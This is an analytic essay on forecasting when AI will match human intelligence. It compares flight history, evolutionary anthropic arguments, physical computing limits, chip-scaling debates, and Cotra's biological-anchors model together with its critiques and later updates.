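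Kokotajlo replies that enough power makes design easier. He says that with engines a hundred times as strong, even crude machines would fly. His example is a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and its weight slung low to keep it steady. But the low weight would not steady it. When the craft tilts, the rotors tilt with it and push it sideways, and nothing turns it upright, so it would still need some means of control. Strong motors have made flying machines much simpler, as in toy drones, but those drones also need sensors and a small computer to stay level.

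Nuclear fusion is a good counterexample to the optimist's rule. The Sun proves that fusion can release energy, and physicists have known since the 1950s that success depends on the fuel's temperature, its density, and how long it holds its heat. In 1995 an experimental reactor at Princeton reached about 510 million degrees Celsius, more than thirty times as hot as the centre of the Sun, but produced less energy than it used. As of 2025, no fusion plant supplied electricity to a grid.

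The Sun produces little power for its size. A cubic metre of its core produces less than 300 watts, about the body heat of three people. It shines brightly because it is enormous, and its gravity has held the fuel together for billions of years. Engineers can't use gravity this way, so they have to confine the fuel with magnets or crush it with lasers. A useful power plant also has to fuse its fuel far faster than the Sun does, so beating nature on one important variable was not enough.

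In AI, engineers can measure the size of a network and how long they train it, but nobody has a formula for how much of either is needed for human-level intelligence. The optimist may therefore have picked the right variables but the wrong amounts. Kokotajlo himself calls the flight case only weak evidence and would like a more thorough study of attempts to build something that already existed in nature.

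### Every observer finds that intelligence evolved

Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but human-level intelligence evolved only once. If repeated evolution is a sign that a problem is easy, then flight was a much easier problem than intelligence, and we can learn little about AI from the Wrights' success.

Even the single case of human evolution is weaker evidence than it looks. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec both argued that engineers could probably build human-level AI within this century, because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight and engineers already do better than evolution in many areas. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this overlooks a selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everybody who asks how likely it was to evolve lives on a planet where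 it did, so they can't learn the odds from their own case.

The existence of human beings proves that intelligence is possible, but by itself it may not be evidence of how easy intelligence is to produce. Whether it is depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which philosophers disagree about. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in separate rooms, numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

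Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only one chance in a hundred if it landed tails:

P(heads) = 1 / (1 + 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with many observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number, you should think tails a hundred times as likely. The room number favours heads by a hundred to one, which cancels this and leaves even odds.

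Under self-sampling, with all evolved intelligent beings as the group, our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Under self-indication, it favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence pointed the other way by a trillion trillion to one. Reaching such a strong conclusion about biology without any biological evidence is a good reason to distrust the assumption, though its defenders accept similar consequences elsewhere.

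For anyone who rejects self-indication, the most useful evidence comes from animals outside our own ancestry, because human observers could exist without them. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The crow line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and one crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook, without any training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So this kind of learning and tool use did not depend on a single lucky event in our own line after that worm.

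In slides on the same question, Shulman describes three possibilities that this leaves open. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, or the step from a crow or chimpanzee to a person may be very hard. Or the wormlike ancestor may have happened to have an unusually good brain plan that later species could easily extend. Evidence of intelligence in octopuses, however strong, can't rule out this last possibility, because they inherited the same plan.

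The lack of a second human-level species is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence is hard to evolve. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, people have caused mass extinctions and taken the role of dominant tool-user, and every other hominid is gone. If the first species to become this intelligent usually prevents a second, nearly every civilisation will be alone on its planet, even if such intelligence evolves fairly easily.

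What is hard for evolution may be easy for an engineer. No animal has wheels on axles, but people have used them for more than five thousand years. To evolve a wheel, an animal would have to get blood and nerves across a turning joint, and a partly evolved wheel would be useless. Evolution has also produced things that no engineer could build, such as the immune system of a mouse. Even with a reliable estimate of how hard intelligence was to evolve, we would therefore need a further argument to draw any conclusion about AI.

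Engineers could avoid that further argument by repeating evolution inside a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing this would need. They allow for about 10²⁵ neurons in all the animals alive at one time, and suppose that engineers want to run a billion years of evolution in one year. With a very simple model of a neuron, which takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations for each simulated second, the computer would have to perform

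10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second.

Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of intelligence range from 10³¹ FLOPS for the crudest models to 10⁴⁴ for the most detailed. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶, and they calculated that another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting only for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would cut the total by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. The calculation is therefore too uncertain to support either a date for AI or a claim that it will never come.

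### Which is better, a butterfly or a Boeing?

Evolved and engineered systems often do the same job, so people can measure and compare them. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals and ten machines by how far each flies on a given amount of energy, and by that distance multiplied by the flier's weight. The table below takes its flight figures from that comparison and adds typical modern figures for muscles, motors, crops and solar panels.

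| Task | Measure | Evolved | Engineered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | Weight × distance per joule | Wandering albatross: 2.2 kg·m | Boeing 747-400: 0.61 kg·m |
| Flying | Distance per kilojoule | Monarch butterfly: 350 km | Boeing 747-400: 2.1 mm |
| Moving a load | Power per kilogram | Bird flight muscle: 100–200 watts | Electric aircraft motor: about 5,000 watts |
| Moving a load | Work from a kilogram of stored energy | Fat and muscle: about 9 megajoules | Lithium battery and motor: about 0.8 megajoules |
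| Using sunlight | Share of the energy captured | Typical crop: about 1% | Solar panel: over 20% |

The butterfly flies more than 150 million times as far as the airliner on the same energy, mainly because it weighs about half a gram. When weight is taken into account, the airliner is almost three times as efficient as the butterfly, and the albatross is only about 3.6 times as efficient as the airliner. The albatross also gets a lot of energy from the wind, which AI Impacts did not count. If the measure were passengers, freight or speed, the airliner would far outperform both animals.

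AI Impacts later added the Airbus Zephyr S, a very light solar-powered drone, which scored about fifty times as high as the albatross on weight times distance. The Zephyr is not in the table because its score doesn't count the sunlight that powers it. Someone could choose whether to include it based on whether they wanted to show that engineers had overtaken birds.

Motors are far more powerful than muscles of the same weight, but fat stores so much more energy than a battery that a migrating bird can cross an ocean where a battery-powered aircraft of the same size would soon come down. Solar panels capture at least twenty times as much of the Sun's energy as a typical crop, but they deliver it as electricity, which somebody must use at once or store. The crop makes food and fuel that keep for months, grows from seed and repairs its own leaves, so whether a panel or a crop is better depends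 on what the user needs.

*Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* makes fun of people who keep choosing measures on which nature wins. It complains that the fastest aircraft flap their wings much less often than birds do, and that no aeroplane could survive the turbulence a hummingbird copes with. The joke works because an airliner plainly doesn't need to flap its wings, but it is much harder to say which human abilities an intelligent machine doesn't need.

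These figures also give some support to Kokotajlo's claim that machines become useful before they become efficient. Measured by weight times distance, the Wright Flyer had about a fiftieth of the albatross's efficiency and a fifth of the butterfly's, yet it carried a person, which no bird could do. But Kokotajlo overstates the point when he says aeroplanes never needed to come anywhere near birds' energy efficiency. Later airliners came within a factor of four of the albatross, and long-distance air travel would have been prohibitively expensive if they had not.

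### Physical law as the limit

If evolved systems are an unreliable guide to the limits of machines, physical law is a better one, because it applies to brains and computers alike. The best-known limit on computing comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, who argued in 1961 that a device must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information. A bit is a single choice between 0 and 1. The minimum depends only on the temperature:

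E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. If it used all of this to erase bits at Landauer's minimum energy, it could erase about 7 × 10²¹ of them every second. Its synapses, the junctions between neurons, pass perhaps 10¹⁵ signals a second at most, so each signal takes at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about seven million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

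The brain may be closer to the limit than this suggests. A single signal could involve many erasures. Heat can also flip bits at random, and keeping such errors down to about one in 10¹⁵ typically takes about fifty times Landauer's minimum energy per bit. The brain must also send signals over long distances, which takes energy even when it erases nothing. Nobody knows how much of the gap these factors explain, so we can't conclude that a machine could do the brain's work with a millionth of the energy.

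Computer chips have plenty of room to improve as well. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, uses up to 700 watts and can perform about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 250 million times Landauer's limit for erasing a single bit. Even if each operation has to erase a thousand bits, the chip uses about 250,000 times the minimum energy.

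Even if the brain were as efficient as physics allows, that would only limit how much computing a machine could do with 20 watts, and a machine can use more. A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains. Designers could also, in principle, reduce the energy needed by using reversible computing, which calculates without erasing information. And no known law sets how many bits a system must erase to be intelligent. Landauer's limit applies to every computer that erases information, which makes it much stronger than Le Conte's limit on flying machines, but today's computers use far more energy than it requires.

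### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of chips

Practical limits might stop progress long before Landauer's limit does. Tim Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that they soon would. Dettmers is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for methods that let AI models run on less memory.

Much of Dettmers's case concerns moving data. A chip can only calculate with data that has reached its processing units, and moving it there takes time and energy. Chips therefore keep a little very fast memory close to these units and a larger amount of slower memory further away. Smaller transistors have made arithmetic far more efficient but have helped memory much less. Dettmers says that memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip, and that designers could easily add more processing units but could not supply them with data fast enough to make them useful.

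Dettmers also argues that steady improvement in AI needs exponentially growing resources. Suppose that each step forward takes ten times as much computing as the last. If chips become ten times cheaper between steps, each step costs the same. If chips stop getting cheaper, a $100 million step is followed by a $1 billion step and then a $10 billion one. He says that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, stopped getting much better for their price around 2018. Since then, designers have relied on gains they can make only once, such as faster memory or storing numbers with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He thinks these gains are nearly exhausted and that AI developers have one or perhaps two years of scaling left.

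The figures for GPUs are less bleak. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, could perform about 0.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second for each watt, and its B200, from 2024, about 2.25 trillion. That is a fivefold gain in energy efficiency without lowering numerical precision. But Dettmers's claim is about price, and the newer chips cost far more.

Dettmers compares the computer's limits with the brain's. He says human intelligence has reached a physical limit because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support a fetus with a larger brain. Even if he is right about pregnancy, that limit comes from human digestion. A data centre also needs power, but it can draw on several power stations.

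A week later Dan Fu replied with an essay. According to *Research POV* (2025), a summary from Together AI, where Fu works, the most advanced training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' theoretical capacity, and the figure is often below 10 per cent when models answer users' questions. Fu thinks better software could recover much of the rest. He adds that the models of late 2025 had been trained on older chips, so nobody had yet seen what the newest and largest clusters could produce.

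Using all of a chip instead of 20 per cent of it would speed up training at most fivefold, and no real program gets that far. Dettmers can fairly say that this is another gain developers can make only once, and that chips stand idle largely because they are waiting for data, which is the problem he began with. Fu answers that poor software causes much of the waiting, and there is good evidence for this. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes a case in which programmers made a large language model run 110 times faster in 26 days without changing the type of chip. Few other programs could improve as much, because the first version of this one barely worked.

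Dettmers forecast one or two more years of scaling, and the lower end of that range already looks too short. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis expected companies to add more than 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, about the power used by 2.5 billion human brains. It was less sure about 2028, mainly because Texas had frozen permits. This much construction is consistent with Dettmers's expectation that costs would grow very fast, but not with his claim that further scaling is about to become physically impossible.

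The disagreement is also partly about what counts as AGI. Dettmers requires it to do both physical and mental work, and he expects robots to learn slowly because data from the physical world is expensive to collect. The two are much closer on software. Both told the podcast that people should already be using AI agents, and Dettmers warned that those who don't will be left behind.

Even if Dettmers is right about every chip, his conclusion depends on how much more computing AGI would need, and he does not give a figure. If ten times as much as today would be enough, better software and one more generation of data centres could supply it. If it takes a million times as much, he is probably right that nobody will build it with anything like today's hardware.

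## Can the brain's computing power tell us when AI will match humans?

Dettmers and Fu disagreed about how much more powerful chips could become, but neither had a figure for how much computing power human-level AI would need. Since the 1980s, several researchers have tried to get that figure from the brain. They estimate how much computing a brain does, measure how fast computers are improving, and calculate when computers will catch up. Like remarks about how long evolution took, this is an effort estimate, but it is more useful because others can check each number separately.

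### What it takes to run a brain

In a 1998 article, Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, because robot vision programs could already do some of the retina's work. He estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That makes 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s.

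In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, and he expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but in 2010 there was still no program that could make such a machine think like a person. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card from 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second, and nobody can make it do everything a person does either.

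Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate each signal. Multiplying these gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Another method scales up from small parts of the brain, as Moravec did. A third applies Landauer's limit to the brain's energy use, and the fourth estimates how much information the brain's cells can send each other.

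Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, with less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so if that is enough, a single chip with the right software could already do a brain's work. Carlsmith did not estimate how hard that software would be to create.

### What it takes to train one

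Developers now create most AI software by training, which takes far more computing than running the finished program. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, therefore asked how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, and when somebody would be able to afford it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, first supposed that developers had only the algorithms of 2020 and a few years to adapt them. The total is then a product of three numbers:

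training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computing the model does for each second of experience. Cotra set F at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, because artificial networks may be less efficient than brains.

N is the number of examples the model needs for training. In existing networks, N rises with the number of parameters, which are the connections that training adjusts. A network of this size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. Cotra's rule for data then gives an N of about 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or 6.5 × 10¹⁴.

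H is the length of each example, which Cotra calls the effective horizon. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the report, defines it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that runs a company might not get feedback on a decision for months.

If H is one year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, the three numbers multiply to 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra used ranges instead of single values and got a median of 10³⁸ FLOP.

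She called the horizon her "biggest source of uncertainty". Her argument for a long horizon starts with people's ability to learn new skills from far fewer examples than AI needs. Natural selection probably improved this ability over many generations, and it could favor one way of learning over another only after the animals that used it had more young. Developers who want a model that learns as efficiently might also have to judge it over months or years.

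But there are several ways to shorten the wait. An experienced person can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results. Developers can also break a long task into short ones, and skills learned on short tasks may work on longer ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 learned with a horizon of about two minutes, though a game takes about 20 minutes. It beat strong human players, mainly through fast combat. Cotra therefore made three estimates, with typical horizons of about 30 seconds, nine hours and one year.

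### A lifetime, a genome and a billion trillion worms

Cotra also made three estimates that use biology differently. For the first, Cotra assumed that training a model takes about as much computing as a child's brain does while growing up. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had learned from about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. The multiplier also drew on a brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the human version typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. This estimate therefore relied on analogies with both other machines and the brain.

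Cotra then assigned less probability to amounts of computing power that companies could already afford. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about a million dollars. She argued that if ten or a hundred times as much computing power were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. This adjustment raised the median for the lifetime estimate from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

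The genome estimate starts from the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA. Evolution searched among genomes, which hold far less information than a list of every connection in the brain would. Perhaps developers could likewise search among models with only 750 million parameters that still do as much computing as a brain. Cotra doubted this and checked what the method implied for a smaller problem, training a model to learn a new video game as quickly as a person does. Her usual method put the cost at about $200 million in 2020, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. The genome method put the cost below $3 million, yet researchers had tried and failed.

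For the evolution estimate, Cotra added up the computing in all the nervous systems of our ancestors and the animals that lived alongside them. She took the average ancestor to be about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Using a very simple model of a neuron, Shulman and Bostrom calculate about 3 × 10⁴⁴ for the whole year of simulation, three thousand times as much. Later accounts of Cotra's report also vary. The blogger Scott Alexander's February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵.

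These are the six biological anchors, with the probability that Cotra gave to each:

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing by one brain up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Size of the brain | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Information in DNA, computing speed of the brain | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Size of the brain | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
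| Long horizon | Size of the brain, length of a generation | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computing by all nervous systems since the first | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | | More than evolution | 10% |

Cotra acknowledged that the weights are judgements, and when she released the draft she described the numbers as "very much in flux". David Roodman, an economist who reviewed an early version, mainly criticised it for averaging across the anchors, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. His criticism is fair, because the anchors rest on different theories of why intelligence takes so much computation, and at most one of them can be the right guide. Averaging them shows how uncertain Cotra was but adds no evidence about which theory is true.

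### When somebody could pay for it

At 2020 prices a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the medium-horizon anchor would have cost about $3 × 10¹⁷, hundreds of times all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected three trends to bring the cost within reach:

- The price of computing would halve every two and a half years.
- Developers would spend $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025. This would double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the output of the largest economy.
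- Better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a total saving of between 100-fold and 100,000-fold.

Researchers now combine such trends in a single measure, effective compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. A model trained with twice the computing and an algorithm twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

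Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 account of Cotra's report, reports the result as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Strictly, these are dates by which somebody could afford the training. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Cotra, makes clear that she used affordability as a stand-in for arrival. Developers might have the money but lack suitable data or a good way to train the model, or they might find a cheaper method first.

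### Why the growth rate mattered so much

Suppose that effective compute grows by the same factor g every year, and that AI needs G times as much of it as the largest model has today. The number of years until somebody can train it is

T = log G / log g.

The largest models of 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's range is roughly 10¹² times higher. In his 2026 review, Alexander writes that Cotra expected growth of 3.6-fold a year and that actual growth was 10.7-fold. A 10¹²-fold increase takes about 21.6 years at the slower rate (12 / log₁₀ 3.6) and about 11.7 years at the faster one.

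An error in the anchor changes the gap, G. If the true requirement is a hundred times higher than Cotra thought, the forecast date moves 3.6 years later at 3.6-fold annual growth, or 1.9 years later at 10.7-fold, however large the original gap was. An error in the growth rate scales the whole waiting time, so it shifts the date most when the goal is far away. With the anchor fixed, raising annual growth from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold makes the forecast date about ten years earlier. At 3.6-fold growth, Cotra would have had to lower the anchor more than 300,000-fold to get the same effect.

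The table applies both rates to each anchor, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020:

| Anchor | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Even at the slower rate, the medium-horizon anchor gives 2041, eleven years before Cotra's median. Part of the difference arises because she put 35 per cent of her probability on higher requirements. The rest comes from slower growth. Her assumptions for this anchor imply growth of only about 2.6-fold a year from 2025, and growth slows again in the early 2040s, when spending reaches its ceiling and the savings from algorithms run out. Alexander's 3.6 therefore looks too high. He also gives 3.6-fold as the measured growth in computing alone, before any gain from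 algorithms, so he may have used that figure by mistake. At 2.5-fold a year, twelve powers of ten take about 30 years.

The 2037 date for the evolution anchor deserves little trust for a different reason, which is that recent growth may be too expensive to sustain. Developers have kept it up partly by spending about two and a half times as much on training each year. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) estimates that if this continued, each developer would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on its next generation of data centres by around 2030, so it assumes that growth will slow.

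### Twenty watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, calling it "The Trick That Never Works" in the title. He argued that brains and computers use their resources too differently for one to predict the other. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI should have arrived when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, comparing computing power is no more useful than comparing wattage, because what a system achieves with a given number of operations depends on its design.

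The history of flight supports this example. An engineer can't tell from a bird's power how much power an aeroplane needs without knowing how each of them stays up. Cotra's own estimates also show how poorly brain size predicts what a model can do. They implied that the language models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. GPT-3 could write a passable essay, which no mouse can, but it could not find food or escape from a cat. These abilities are separate dimensions on Armer's continuum, so brain size alone can't place a machine on all of them.

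Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation where Cotra worked, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions the report does not make. The report supports him to some extent. Cotra's three horizon estimates use the brain only to set the size of the model, and take the amount of data from experiments with real neural networks. She also allowed for a requirement anywhere between 10²⁴ and more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, so she was not claiming that machines and brains use computing in the same way. Still, the size of the brain affects the total twice, since a larger model does more computing for each example and also needs more examples. A hundredfold error in Carlsmith's figure changes the training total about 4,000-fold, which moves the date by 6.5 years at 3.6-fold growth a year or 3.5 years at 10.7-fold.

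Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make such calculations irrelevant. If existing methods could not produce AGI until the 2050s, he reasoned, people would probably discover better ones first. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks no such break had happened by February 2026. He considers the nearest candidate, the 2024 move to models that use more computing to reason before they answer, too small to count. But he thinks Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner than the report's median, because the argument holds whether existing methods improve quickly or somebody replaces them.

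Yudkowsky's remaining complaint was about the record of such forecasts. In Alexander's paraphrase, somebody will publish a biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away even when it is only two years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away when she published it. This is a reason to be suspicious of her forecast, but it doesn't identify an error or show whether to expect AI earlier or later.

### Growth in disguise

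The blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower objection that has held up better. He argued that the report was an elaborate way of assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper, as it had under Moore's law, the trend for chips to hold more and more transistors. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers will be able to afford any of the anchors, even a rerun of evolution. A few growth rates, to which Cotra had given less attention, then matter much more than the hundreds of pages about brains and horizons.

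Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth, and that working out what follows from them is still useful. That is true, but a forecaster can safely assume there will be no meteor, and Cotra's growth rates were much less certain. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, about the price of computing, spending on training and progress in algorithms. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that their answers differed substantially from Cotra's. Replacing her growth rates with theirs lowers the model's estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2070 to about 35 per cent.

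Those superforecasters were too pessimistic about growth. Nostalgebraist worried most that hardware would stop improving, and so far it hasn't. He also mentioned, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about programs that classify images, which turned out to be the report's most serious weakness.

Two OpenAI researchers, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra thought this was probably too fast for transformative AI, because many researchers had worked directly on improving the image benchmark, and nobody could do that for a system that didn't exist yet. She also expected such a system to need progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement. So she assumed a halving time of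 two to three and a half years. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and that there was "massive room for judgment".

Later measurements of leading AI models found a gain of about threefold a year, which halves the computing needed every seven or eight months. Over ten years, halving every two years cuts the computing needed by a factor of 32, the rate in the image study cuts it by a factor of about 180, and a threefold yearly gain cuts it by a factor of about 59,000. Alexander attributes the difference to algorithms improving slowly on tasks that have become easy, such as matching a 2012 image classifier, and much faster on the hardest tasks of the day.

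### The report card

Several people have since rerun the calculation with better data. In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a successor model by Tom Davidson that accounts for AI helping to develop better AI. Alexander takes his growth figures from a 2025 report card on this model by John Crox, who used measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing.

Cotra's hardware forecast for 2025 was close. She expected prices at which $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and training Grok 4, which xAI released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶. However, developers were spending closer to half a billion dollars on their largest runs and getting more computing per dollar than she expected. She greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. For the medium-horizon anchor, she expected a gain of about 5.7-fold between 2020 and 2025, but growth of threefold a year gives 243-fold. As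 a result, the effective compute of the largest models in 2025 was about 50 times what she had expected, almost entirely because of algorithms.

Cotra's hardware forecast also becomes too slow after 2025. It assumes that the largest training runs grow about 1.9-fold a year, while *Takeoff speeds update* reports that Epoch measured four- to fivefold growth. Alexander blames the failed date mainly on algorithms. That is right for the first five years, but given how fast algorithms improved, the forecast would still have been too late even if spending had grown only as slowly as Cotra assumed.

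Davidson's model originally predicted that AI could do all the work in the economy by about 2040. *Takeoff speeds update* raises the model's growth rate for effective compute from 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, and lowers the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The lower requirement is based on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, and on Davidson's estimate that going from 1 per cent to 100 per cent takes a millionfold increase in effective compute.

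| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement brings the date forward by more years than the faster growth does, which is an important exception to the idea that only growth rates matter. A hundredfold error in the requirement moves the date only a little, but this change was about 5,000-fold, and it was made in a model with slow growth. The update's weak point is the 2.5 per cent figure, which its author admits is hard to establish from data. Different guesses about what AI could do in 2024 give noticeably different requirements, though the author found that the final dates changed little.

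### Karnofsky's bound

Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's report but still finds it useful, because he reads it as setting limits on when AI will match humans. In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that computing power will go from clearly insufficient to plentiful within this century. In 2020 nobody could afford to train a model the size of a brain on difficult tasks. On most assumptions about growth, developers will be able to afford that well before 2100, and perhaps also nearly as much computation as the whole of evolution used. Anyone who thinks AI will take longer must then explain what is missing other than computing power.

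*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* (2023) sets out the two assumptions this argument needs. Computing power must be the main obstacle to human-level AI, and developers must not be much worse than nature at turning it into intelligence. If both hold, human-level AI becomes possible by the time developers have as much computing power as nature used.

The second assumption is harder to defend. Cotra supports it by noting that AlphaStar played StarCraft better than nearly any person, although it used less computing than our ancestors' nervous systems performed in a single second. She adds that natural selection used far larger populations than it needed and got very noisy results, because many well-adapted animals die by accident. These are good reasons to think engineers can be more efficient than evolution. But the 10⁴¹ FLOP cover only nervous systems, not the world animals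 lived in, with its weather, prey and rivals. Cotra assumes that developers would have suitable environments and data. A simulated world that is too simple might never reward intelligence, however long the simulation runs. Evolution may also have used far less computing on Earth than it would usually need, because of the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe.

A wrong median does not refute the report if it is read as a bound, since an AI that arrives in 2030 has arrived before 2100. But this reading makes the forecast less useful, because someone planning in 2020 would have wanted to know whether to prepare for 2030 or 2080. Karnofsky also did not use the report only as a bound. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he gave its conclusions as a more than 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about 50 per cent by 2055, and wrote that his own best guesses were similar.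 He added that the report's dates were more likely to be too late than too early, especially because it probably assumed training tasks that were too long.

### What the brain contributed

Growth rates alone can't give a date without an estimate of how much computing power transformative AI would need. In 2020, Cotra had little besides the anchors on which to base that estimate. AI systems did too little useful work for anyone to measure what share of research they automated and project from there. The anchors at least made it reasonable to expect transformative AI within decades, when many people thought it was centuries away or impossible.

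The brain's computing power does much less to determine the decade in which AI will match humans. The lifetime anchor requires thirteen powers of ten less computation than the evolution anchor, a difference of 23 years if computation grows 3.6-fold a year. Where the answer falls in that range depends mainly on how long the training tasks have to be, which we can't learn by counting synapses. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that removing every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours or days hardly changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. He is unsure whether this means the method worked as intended or was lucky.

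As AI has become more useful, forecasters have been able to use direct evidence about machines instead of comparisons with the brain. *Takeoff speeds update* starts from the tasks that AI can already do, though Davidson's estimate of the remaining gap still draws partly on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

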